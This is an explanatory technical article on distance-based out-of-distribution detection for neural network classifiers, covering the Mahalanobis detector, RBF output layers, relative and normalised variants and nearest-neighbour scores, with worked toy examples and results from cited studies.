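# Distance-based uncertainty scores for neural networks: the Mahalanobis detector, radial basis function output layers, and what they miss

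## What a distance score measures, and the kinds of uncertainty

A distance-based uncertainty score increases as an input gets farther from a neural network's training examples. It is usually used with a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, to decide which predictions a person should check. Such scores belong to the deterministic uncertainty methods, which estimate uncertainty from one network with fixed weights in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network). Their main attraction is that they need little computation. The standard strong alternative, the deep ensemble, trains several networks from different random starting weights and measures how much their predictions disagree, so an ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run.

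Suppose a clinic trains a classifier on 5,000 photographs of skin lesions, each labeled benign or malignant according to its biopsy result. Someone then uploads a photograph of a fungal rash or, by mistake, a carpet. The network has no output for "neither", so the probabilities it assigns to benign and malignant must still sum to 1, and its training did not determine what those probabilities should be for a carpet.

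### Why softmax confidence can stay high

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used it as a baseline for detecting wrong predictions and inputs from a different distribution, and it remains the usual point of comparison. They called it a "misleading confidence proxy" when viewed in isolation.

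A softmax classifier can assign high confidence to inputs far from its training data, largely because its last layer is linear. The difference between two classes' logits is zero on the boundary between them and grows in proportion to the distance from it. Softmax depends only on these differences, so confidence measures how far an input lies to one side of a boundary. That boundary extends indefinitely through regions with no training examples.

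*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's softmax confidence towards 1. The hidden units of a ReLU network output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As $t$ grows, the scaled input $tx$ eventually enters one region and never leaves it, because the regions are convex and finite in number. There the logits change linearly with $t$, at a different rate for each class, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit and the softmax probability of that class tends to 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same linear part within a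 region. Dividing all logits by a fixed "temperature", a common correction for overconfidence, does not help, since the gap still grows without limit.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Its confidence averaged 94.9% on CIFAR-10's own test images, 80.0% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 82.5% on smoothed noise. They also scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. The network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the resulting images.

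A user cannot judge from averages alone how well a threshold would detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The usual summary is the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random OOD input as more suspect than a random in-distribution one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When low confidence was used to flag OOD inputs, the CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of 0.850 on the house numbers. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

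Softmax confidence is a poor but not useless detector, and specialised scores beat it by less than the theorem might suggest. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gathers AUROCs from earlier papers. For the same pair of datasets, Lee and colleagues (2018) reported 0.899 for softmax and 0.939 for a distance score, while van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) reported 0.906 and 0.927. The softmax baseline varies across papers from Hein's 0.850 to 0.918, a wider range than either gain. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the gain was larger, with 0.955 for distance and 0.843 for softmax.

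### Distance in feature space

Hein and colleagues set a second theorem beside the first, about an older kind of classifier, the radial basis function (RBF) network. Its logits are sums of bumps, one centred on each training example $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Every bump fades with distance. Far from all the training examples every logit is close to zero, and softmax gives each class a probability near $1/K$. The theorem also puts a number on "far". Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training example and $A$ the largest total difference between two classes' weights $a_{kl}$. Then no class departs from $1/K$ by more than $\epsilon$ once

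$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right)$$

With ten classes, $A = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that happens at $r \approx 2.6/\sqrt{\gamma}$, and for larger $r$ every class gets between 9% and 11%. Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks "a very important open problem".

The distances in this theorem run between raw inputs, and for photographs such distances mean little. Moving a lesion a few pixels to the left changes many pixel values and nothing of medical interest. Distance scores for deep networks work in feature space instead. The feature map, here $\phi$, is the part of the network that turns an input into a vector before the final prediction, and feature space is the space in which those vectors lie. The class centroid $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of class $c$. The simplest distance score is then the distance to the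 nearest centroid:

$$d(x) = \min_c \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_c \rVert$$

Other versions measure the distance to individual training examples, or use the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in units of the data's spread in each direction.

A toy example shows how weakly the two scores are related. Suppose the lesion classifier has two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with the benign centroid at (0, 0) and the malignant one at (4, 0). Suppose also that the malignant logit exceeds the benign one by $2(z_1 - 2)$. The decision boundary is then the vertical line $z_1 = 2$.

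| Position in feature space | Softmax confidence | Distance to nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), the malignant centroid | 0.982 | 0 |
| (2, 0), midway between the centroids | 0.500 | 2 |
| (4, 9) | 0.982 | 9 |
| (10, 0) | above 0.999 | 6 |

The input at (4, 9) gets the same confidence as a typical malignant lesion, although it lies nine units from the centroid. Confidence is even higher at (10, 0), because that input has moved away from the boundary as well as from the data. At the midway point, the classifier gives both classes equal probability, although this input is closer to a centroid than either of the other two.

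The carpet is a "far" OOD input because it does not resemble the training data. The rash is a "near" OOD input, which is harder to detect. A distance score can detect either one only if the feature map places it away from the lesions, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

Distance-based outputs are older than the literature on uncertainty in deep networks. LeNet-5, the digit-reading network that LeCun and colleagues published in 1998, had an RBF output loss, according to the documentation of a reimplementation (mlhub-pytorch's *LeNet-5 CNN*). Later classifiers replaced it with softmax, which pairs naturally with the cross-entropy loss they train on. In 2018, Lee and colleagues fitted a Mahalanobis detector to the features of a trained network. Two years later, van Amersfoort and colleagues revived the RBF output layer in Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), a classifier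 whose output for each class falls as the distance to that class's centroid grows.

In the July 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg classify the two lines of work separately. They put DUQ and two successors among the methods that produce an uncertainty estimate, and the Mahalanobis distance among the OOD detection scores that users add to a trained network. They rate the DUQ group's OOD detection as comparable to that of deep ensembles, with only the computation needed to run a single network. This rating deserves some caution because it is a qualitative grade, and the evidence they name for it is the paper that introduced one of the three methods.

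### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A distance score is a single number, but a prediction can be uncertain for several unrelated reasons. The most common division is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the label that remains even if the true label probabilities are known. For example, two lesions can look the same in a photograph and have different biopsy results. If 60% of lesions with that appearance are malignant, the best possible prediction is a 0.6 probability of malignancy, which still leaves the next biopsy result uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that probability, and better data, a better model or better training could reduce it.

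Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the choice of features or model class. If the clinic gives the model the patient's age as well as the photograph, some of what looked like chance may become predictable.

### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty can come from the data, the model or the training. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, an early draft that they have since replaced, divide it into three sources: the limits of the model class, the randomness of the training procedure and the randomness of the training sample. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, consider five sources and argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete.

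| Source | What it is | In the lesion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The gap between the truth and the best predictor in the model class | A network with too few units cannot represent how colour and border combine, whatever its weights |
| Estimation bias | The gap between that best predictor and the average prediction over repeated datasets and training runs | A penalty on large weights flattens a sharp rise in risk for one rare lesion type, in every run |
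| Data uncertainty | Variation from having drawn this training set and not another of the same size | Another 5,000 photographs would have included more of the rare type, and the prediction would have moved |
| Procedural uncertainty | Variation from random choices in training, such as initial weights and data order | A second run on the same photographs predicts 0.25 where the first predicted 0.15 |
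| Distributional uncertainty | Test inputs come from a different distribution than the training data | The clinic lends the network to a hospital with other cameras and other patients |

Approximation error and estimation bias together make up systematic bias, the gap between the truth and the average prediction over repeated datasets and training runs. Jiménez and colleagues think estimation bias deserves more attention than it gets. Large neural networks can in principle represent almost any function, so their approximation error should nearly vanish. But training on a finite dataset always requires some regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, and regularisation pulls the average prediction away from the truth.

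Data and procedural uncertainty, by contrast, are both variance: they describe how predictions scatter around their own average. If $y$ is 1 for malignant and 0 for benign, $p$ is the true probability of malignancy, $\hat p$ the prediction of one trained network and $\bar p$ the average prediction over datasets and runs, then the expected squared error at a given input splits into noise, squared bias and variance:

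$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat p)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p-\bar p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat p)$$

If a lesion has $p = 0.6$ and retrained networks predict 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then the noise term is 0.24, the bias term is 0.16 and the variance is 0.0025. Someone who looked only at the variance would conclude that the prediction had little uncertainty, even though nearly every retrained network would be wrong by about 0.4.

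Papers use these terms differently. In some, "data uncertainty" means noise in the labels, which is aleatoric, but in the scheme above it means uncertainty due to the random choice of training sample, which is epistemic and shrinks as the sample grows. Jiménez and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as "data-related" in their abstract, which could invite this confusion. The meaning of "model uncertainty" also varies. Huang and colleagues use it for approximation error alone, while Jiménez and colleagues also include estimation bias.

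### Where distance scores fit

Jiménez and colleagues place distance methods in this scheme in a single paragraph, using the Mahalanobis detector and DUQ as examples. They write that these methods "implicitly capture a form of distributional uncertainty", because distance from the training data correlates with regions where predictions are unreliable. The methods do not divide epistemic uncertainty into its data and procedural parts or account for systematic bias. The paper reports no experiment on this point. None of the eight methods it tests, which include deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, scores an input by its distance in feature space.

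Most of the claim still follows from how a distance score works. The calculation uses only one trained network and one training set, so it can't separate the effect of a different training sample from the effect of a different training run. It also doesn't use the true label probabilities. If the feature map places a rare malignant type in the middle of the benign lesions, the network can predict 0.2 on every retraining while the distance stays small.

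Gillis and Trappenberg support the procedural part of the claim with a different argument. Training from different starting weights can produce quite different solutions that fit the data about equally well, and they point out that a single deterministic network does not represent the disagreement among those solutions. Their tables still label what DUQ and its successors measure as epistemic uncertainty. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), also classifies distances in feature space as an approach to epistemic uncertainty. That label is defensible, but it covers all five sources, and a reader could easily take a low distance to mean that uncertainty from every one of them is low.

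The claim about distributional uncertainty is less certain, because the correlation between distance and unreliable predictions is an empirical matter and will vary with the feature map and the dataset. Distance can also rise with data uncertainty, even though the score does not separate it out. Where the clinic has few photographs of a lesion type, a new example may well lie far from the training features, and its prediction may also change a good deal from one sample of 5,000 to the next. The score does not estimate how much the prediction would change.

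## Fitting a Mahalanobis detector to a trained network

The plain distance to the nearest centroid treats a gap of one unit the same in every direction of feature space, even though some features vary more than others. If benign lesions commonly differ from one another by three units in one feature and by a tenth of a unit in another, a gap of one unit is ordinary in the first and very unusual in the second. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this difference in spread. Lee and colleagues (2018) used it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* to build a detector that works with any trained softmax classifier without changing the network's weights.

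### The procedure

1. Run every training image through the network and record its feature vector $\phi(x_i)$, usually the output of the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its logits.
2. Compute the class centroids $\mu_c$.
3. Subtract from every vector the centroid of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all $N$ differences.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every centroid and keep the smallest.
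5. Flag the input if that number exceeds a threshold. A common choice is the value that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, preferably ones the network did not train on.

The covariance matrix and the score are

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}, \qquad M(x)=\min_c\,\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

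All classes share $\Sigma$, which is the average of the classes' own covariances, weighted by class size. As Mucsányi and colleagues point out, this differs from the covariance of the whole dataset because it leaves out the gaps between centroids. Sharing $\Sigma$ also avoids having to invert a separate covariance matrix for each class, which can be impossible. For example, the network that Lee and colleagues used has 512 features in its last hidden layer, but CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has only 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix computed from 500 vectors in 512 dimensions has no inverse.

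Lee and colleagues justified the method by a link between softmax and Gaussian distributions. Suppose the features $z$ of each class follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\beta_c$ be the frequency of class $c$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(c\mid z)\;\propto\;\beta_c\exp\!\Big(\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c-\tfrac12 z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z\Big)$$

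The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. This leaves a softmax over linear functions of $z$, which is what the last layer of a classifier computes. Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained softmax network "might also follow" such Gaussians.

This inference is weak, because many other feature distributions lead to the same softmax. Lee and colleagues supported it by assigning test images to the class with the nearest centroid in Mahalanobis distance, which matched the accuracy of the softmax layer on three datasets. That result provides little evidence about detection, because the term that cancels, $z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$, does not affect which class is nearest but makes the score grow far from the data.

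### A worked example

In the toy lesion classifier, the benign centroid is at (0, 0) and the malignant one at (4, 0). Let the shared covariance be $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.25)$, so that lesions of either class have a standard deviation of 1 in $z_1$ and 0.5 in $z_2$. The score is then

$$M = \min\big(z_1^2,\,(z_1-4)^2\big) + 4z_2^2$$

Lesion A is at (0, 1) and lesion C is at (2, 0). A has the typical benign value of $z_1$ but lies two standard deviations out in $z_2$, so it scores 4. Its squared distance to the malignant centroid is 20. C is two standard deviations from both centroids in $z_1$ and also scores 4. The two lesions get the same score even though A is an unusual benign lesion and C lies halfway between two classes. Softmax confidence separates them, at 0.98 for A and 0.50 for C.

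Whether a squared distance of 4 is high depends on the number of features. With two Gaussian features, about 13.5% of a class has a squared distance of at least 4 from its own centroid, and the 95% threshold would be about 6, so the detector would accept both lesions. With 512 Gaussian features, the average squared distance is 512, so 4 would be unusually low. A raw Mahalanobis score is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and a user should convert it to a percentile among the scores of held-out in-distribution images.

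### Input perturbation and layer weights

Lee and colleagues added two refinements to this score. The first shifts every pixel of the input by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction reduces the distance to the nearest centroid, and then computes the score again:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big)$$

The shift helps because it widens the gap in distance between in-distribution and OOD inputs. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) summarise evidence that the distance usually changes faster for in-distribution inputs than for OOD ones. The shift requires a backward pass to compute the gradient and a second forward pass, so the detector loses part of its computational advantage.

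The second refinement applies the procedure at several depths of the network. Each channel of a hidden layer holds a grid of values, one per image position, and averaging each grid gives one feature vector per layer. Each layer $\ell$ has its own centroids and covariance, and the final score is a weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. Logistic regression fits the weights $\alpha_\ell$ using examples of in-distribution and OOD images.

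Lee and colleagues measured the effect of each addition on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using SVHN images of house numbers as OOD inputs. They also compared their detector with ODIN, an earlier method that perturbs the input to raise the softmax confidence.

| Score | AUROC | House numbers detected when 95% of CIFAR-10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 86.6% |
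| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.939 | 54.5% |
| With input perturbation | 0.983 | 92.3% |
| With layer weights | 0.984 | 91.5% |
| With both | 0.991 | 96.4% |

The plain score performed much worse than ODIN, and most of the method's early reputation came from the two refinements. Both need tuning, and Lee and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights using 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they later tested on. Someone who deploys a detector rarely has a sample of the OOD inputs it will need to detect.

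They therefore also tuned the detector on adversarial images, which are training-type images with small pixel changes chosen to mislead the classifier. For a ResNet (a common type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, detection of one set of scene photographs fell only slightly, from 98.9% to 98.1%, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, detection of house numbers fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested the tuned detector on kinds of OOD images absent from its tuning data. With a CIFAR-100 network, its AUROC on small ImageNet photographs fell from 0.974 to 0.719. A published result for the full method therefore estimates how well it detects a known kind of OOD input, and the row for the plain score is a fairer guide to detection of an unknown kind.

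### Relative Mahalanobis distance

House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, but on near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, the plain Mahalanobis score can do worse than softmax confidence. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied why this happens in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The two datasets contain similar photographs of different classes.

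They split the score into contributions from separate directions, the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. The squared distance is $\sum_d l_d^2/\lambda_d$, where $l_d$ is the gap between input and centroid along direction $d$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance in that direction. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, OOD inputs were clearly farther from the centroid than in-distribution ones. In the remaining directions, the two groups had similar distances, but these directions still made up a large part of the sum, and their random variation obscured the difference in the first 120.

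The remedy is to fit one more Gaussian, this time to all the training features without regard to class, and to subtract the squared distance under it. With $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ as the mean and covariance of the whole training set, the relative Mahalanobis distance is

$$R(x)=\min_c\Big[\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)\Big]-\big(\phi(x)-\mu_0\big)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_0\big)$$

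This is a log likelihood ratio, up to a constant and a factor of two. It compares how well the input fits the closest class with how well it fits the training data as a whole.

If the toy classifier's training data has equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions, the mean of all the data is (2, 0). The variance in $z_1$ is 5, of which 1 comes from variation within the classes and 4 from the gap between their means. The class means are the same in $z_2$, so the variance there stays at 0.25.

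| Position | Squared distance to nearest centroid | Squared distance under the all-data Gaussian | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the benign centroid | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| A, at (0, 1) | 4 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| C, at (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (10, 0) | 36 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| (0, 100) | 40,000 | 40,000.8 | −0.8 |

The relative distance breaks the tie between A and C. A now scores like an ordinary benign lesion, because it is unusual in a feature that does not distinguish the classes, while C keeps its score of 4. But the point (0, 100) also scores −0.8, the same as the benign centroid, although it lies 200 standard deviations away. The correction removes every direction in which the classes do not differ, so the score cannot flag an input that is unusual only in those directions.

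In a real fit the cancellation is only approximate, because the sample means of two classes are never exactly equal in any feature. Suppose the clinic has 2,500 photographs of each class. A chance difference of 0.02 between the class means in $z_2$ would be unremarkable. If the malignant mean is higher, the relative distance of (0, 100) becomes 4.0. If the benign mean is higher, it becomes 0.8. The difference slightly tilts the direction that separates the classes, and the tilt has a large effect on a point so far out. The score does react to such inputs, but how much it reacts depends partly on chance differences in the sample.

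For networks trained from scratch, Ren and colleagues found that the relative distance raised the AUROC in all three of their near-OOD tests.

| Training data and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| DNA sequences, unseen kinds of sequence | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |

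The relative distance beat softmax confidence by between 0.004 and 0.025 in AUROC, so most of its improvement over the plain distance only closed the gap by which the plain distance had trailed softmax confidence. On the DNA data, the plain distance got worse as the classifier got better. Its AUROC fell from 0.662 early in training to 0.531 at the end, while test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off.

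Ren and colleagues then tested pre-trained networks, which have already learned general features from a large dataset. Without further training, the relative distance raised the language model BERT's AUROC for detecting user requests outside a set of known intents from 0.755 to 0.920. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on the in-distribution data, removed this gain, with 0.979 for the plain distance and 0.976 for the relative one. They guess that fine-tuning makes most features useful for telling the classes apart and so leaves little for the correction to remove. On the DNA data, the relative distance still did better after fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.720 against 0.559 for the plain distance. They also report a lasting gain for the image network BiT on CIFAR-100, but their figures before and after fine-tuning are identical, which looks like a copying error.

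### Class labels and low-variance directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi had reached a nearly opposite conclusion about which directions matter. They doubted the detector's assumption that all classes share one covariance, and they wanted to know why the detector worked anyway. A softmax layer compares classes largely by the angle of the feature vector, so each class tends to spread outwards along its own ray, and classes that point in different directions cannot have the same covariance.

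They took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, again with house numbers as OOD inputs, and fitted a single Gaussian to all the features, ignoring the class labels. This gave an AUROC of 0.939, the same as the version with one centroid per class. They then divided the 512 directions by variance. A new classifier trained on only the nine directions with the largest variance reached 94.1% accuracy, as high as with all 512, while one trained on the other 503 reached only 20.5%. For detection, however, the nine directions gave an AUROC of only 0.881, while the other 503 gave 0.941, slightly better than the score using all 512.

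In this experiment, most of the useful signal came from the kind of direction that the relative distance is meant to remove. The choice of OOD data probably explains this. House numbers can produce unusual feature values in directions that barely vary among animals and vehicles, whereas an unfamiliar animal resembles the training photographs in most respects and differs in the features that distinguish one animal from another. Neither paper runs both analyses on both kinds of OOD input, so this explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, the choice between the plain and the relative distance also determines which kind of OOD input the detector tends to miss.

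The evidence on whether class labels help is mixed. In a test with layer weights and unfamiliar kinds of OOD images, Kamoi and Kobayashi's label-free score did worse than the original on CIFAR-10 (0.929 against 0.965 for small ImageNet photographs) and slightly better on CIFAR-100 (0.741 against 0.719). Adding ODIN's output to the label-free score raised the CIFAR-100 figure to 0.863. This fits their view that distance and softmax confidence draw on different information, so it is probably worth keeping both scores when both are available.

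### Which layer to use

Most applications take the features from the last hidden layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this choice on chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, pasted grey squares or white rings onto held-out scans, and computed a Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network. The score detected the squares poorly at the last hidden layer and better at earlier ones. It detected the rings best at yet another depth, and layer weights optimised for one artefact worsened detection of the other.

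They then used real differences between scans. In one test, they trained the network to recognise fluid around the lungs using scans without medical devices, and the OOD inputs were scans that showed a pacemaker. In another, they trained it on men's scans and used women's scans as the OOD inputs.

| Score | AUROC, pacemakers | AUROC, women's scans |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.584 | 0.570 |
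| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers, equal weights | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers except the last hidden one | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

At the last hidden layer, the detector was little better than guessing. A pacemaker is irrelevant to whether there is fluid around the lungs, so training doesn't push the network to preserve information about it in the final features. Inputs that clearly differ can therefore end up with similar features. The same could happen in the lesion classifier with a ruler or a pen mark in the photograph.

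The best-layer figures are upper bounds, because Anthony and Kamnitsas picked each layer by its performance on the OOD scans. The best layer for the women's scans was also earlier in the network than the best layer for the pacemakers. Anthony and Kamnitsas proposed running four detectors at different depths and flagging a scan if any detector's score exceeds its threshold. This raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on in-distribution and OOD scans, to 71.4% over both tasks, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum of scores. They also used the test data to set the thresholds. Because they fitted a separate covariance for each class, the exact figures may not carry over to Lee and colleagues' version, which uses one covariance for all classes.

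If a user has no OOD examples and is mainly worried about unfamiliar objects or artefacts, weighting the earlier layers equally seems a safer default than using the last hidden layer alone. The evidence for this comes from one type of medical image and two fairly small networks. Research on large pre-trained networks mostly uses only the final features instead.

### Feature length and the Gaussian assumption

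The method works much better on some large pre-trained networks than on others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared networks trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their OOD inputs included NINCO, a set of photographs from which anything belonging to an ImageNet class has been removed. They report the false-positive rate, here the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

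Two of their networks are vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. One, a SwinV2, has 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, and the other, a ViT trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation, has 84.5%. The plain Mahalanobis detector accepted 58.2% of NINCO with the SwinV2 and 31.3% with the ViT, so it did much worse with the more accurate classifier. With the SwinV2, even softmax confidence did better than the Mahalanobis detector, accepting 48.2%.

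Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$. In high dimensions, vectors from one Gaussian nearly all have similar lengths. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, about 95% of vectors have a length between 30.6 and 33.4. The lengths of the ViT's feature vectors were roughly as a Gaussian predicts. The SwinV2's lengths varied far more within each class, and their average also differed a good deal between classes. The shared covariance also fitted the SwinV2's features badly. On a measure of how far the classes' own variances depart from the shared one, the SwinV2 scored 0.26 and the ViT 0.05.

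As a result, the SwinV2 detector gave short vectors small distances and long vectors large ones, whether or not the input was in-distribution. Many OOD inputs have short vectors, so the detector mistook them for in-distribution inputs. Plain black or single-colour images are an extreme case, because they tend to produce weak activations throughout a network. The SwinV2 detector failed 10 of 17 simple noise and colour tests that any detector ought to pass.

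The correction is to divide every feature vector by its length before fitting the centroids and covariance, and to do the same to each new input:

$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2}$$

With this change, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, the SwinV2's false-positive rate on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, by coincidence the ViT's original figure, and it failed none of the 17 simple tests. They repeated the comparison on 44 pre-trained networks and five OOD datasets:

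| Score | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised features | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 34.9% |

Normalising helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with the same mix of augmentation and regularisation, whose feature lengths were already well behaved. One of them rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. Normalising discards the length of each feature vector, so two inputs whose features point the same way become identical even if one vector is ten times as long. Plotting the lengths of the training features, overall and by class, would show whether the correction is likely to help.

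Müller and Hein's results also allow a comparison of the plain and relative distances. For ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network, the relative distance lowered the false-positive rate on NINCO from 30.3% to 28.1% but raised it from 30.4% to 33.2% on close-up photographs of textures. One would expect this trade-off if the correction removes some of the signal for inputs unlike the training data, but the differences are small and SwinV2 improved on both datasets. On average, normalising the features helped more than using the relative distance.

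The lowest false-positive rate on NINCO in the comparison was 18.4%, so even the best of these detectors let through nearly one in five unfamiliar photographs.

### Nearest neighbours and several clusters

A more radical response to a poor Gaussian fit is not to fit one. Nearest-neighbour detectors store the features of the training set and score a new input by its distance to the $k$-th closest of them, usually after normalising all the vectors. If $\hat\phi_{(k)}$ is that neighbour, the score is

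$$d_k(x)=\lVert\hat\phi(x)-\hat\phi_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

The method doesn't require classes to have a particular shape, and it needs no labels. Its main drawback is storage. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images with 1,024 features each, storing every vector takes about 1.3 billion numbers, while 1,000 centroids and one covariance matrix take about 2 million.

The extra freedom did not improve detection in the largest comparison available here. Normalised Mahalanobis beat nearest neighbours on all 44 of Müller and Hein's ImageNet networks, and plain Mahalanobis beat it on 35. The SwinV2 was one of the nine exceptions, with an average of 41.6% for plain Mahalanobis and 40.0% for nearest neighbours. A covariance matrix records which directions normally vary, information that a simple distance between stored vectors leaves out.

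Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that some training images have extreme feature values, and that their stored vectors can lie closer to near-OOD inputs than to ordinary in-distribution ones. To address this, they cap each feature of the stored vectors at a chosen distance from its mean. On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, this reduced the false-positive rate of the nearest-neighbour detector by 5.65 points on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs.

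Liu and colleagues class iNaturalist as near-OOD and the texture photographs as far-OOD, and they found iNaturalist harder for the nearest-neighbour detector. The textures were harder on all three networks for which Müller and Hein give separate results. On ConvNeXtV2, the detector accepted 6.5% of iNaturalist and 32.9% of the textures as in-distribution. So how "near" a dataset is depends on the network's features as well as the content of the photographs.

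Nearest neighbours are also a natural choice when a class forms several clusters. Suppose the clinic's benign lesions come in two types, centred at (0, −3) and (0, 3), each with the small spread of the earlier example. Their joint mean is (0, 0), where there are no lesions. An unfamiliar rash at that point gets a Mahalanobis score of 0, the lowest possible. If each type had its own centroid and kept the original covariance, the rash would score 36.

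Fitting several Gaussians per class would solve this in principle, but a user would have to choose the number of clusters and would have fewer images to estimate each one. Müller and Hein report that attempts to fit Gaussian mixtures to pre-trained networks of ImageNet size have so far failed. A more flexible model also does not always detect better. When Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians in the relative distance with normalising flows, which are neural networks that can learn far more complicated distributions, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 fell from 0.810 to 0.783.

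The Mahalanobis detector is hard to fit to text generators because they have no classes in the usual sense. A translation model chooses each word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary, but treating every entry as a class would require tens of thousands of centroids. Fitting a single Gaussian to the features of whole input sentences avoids this but can describe the features poorly. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) plotted such features for translation models and found several separate clusters, so a single mean need not lie close to typical sentences, and input in the wrong language can fall nearer to it than the Gaussian model would suggest. They instead scored the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word. Their score also works when a model is available only through an online interface and users cannot extract its features.

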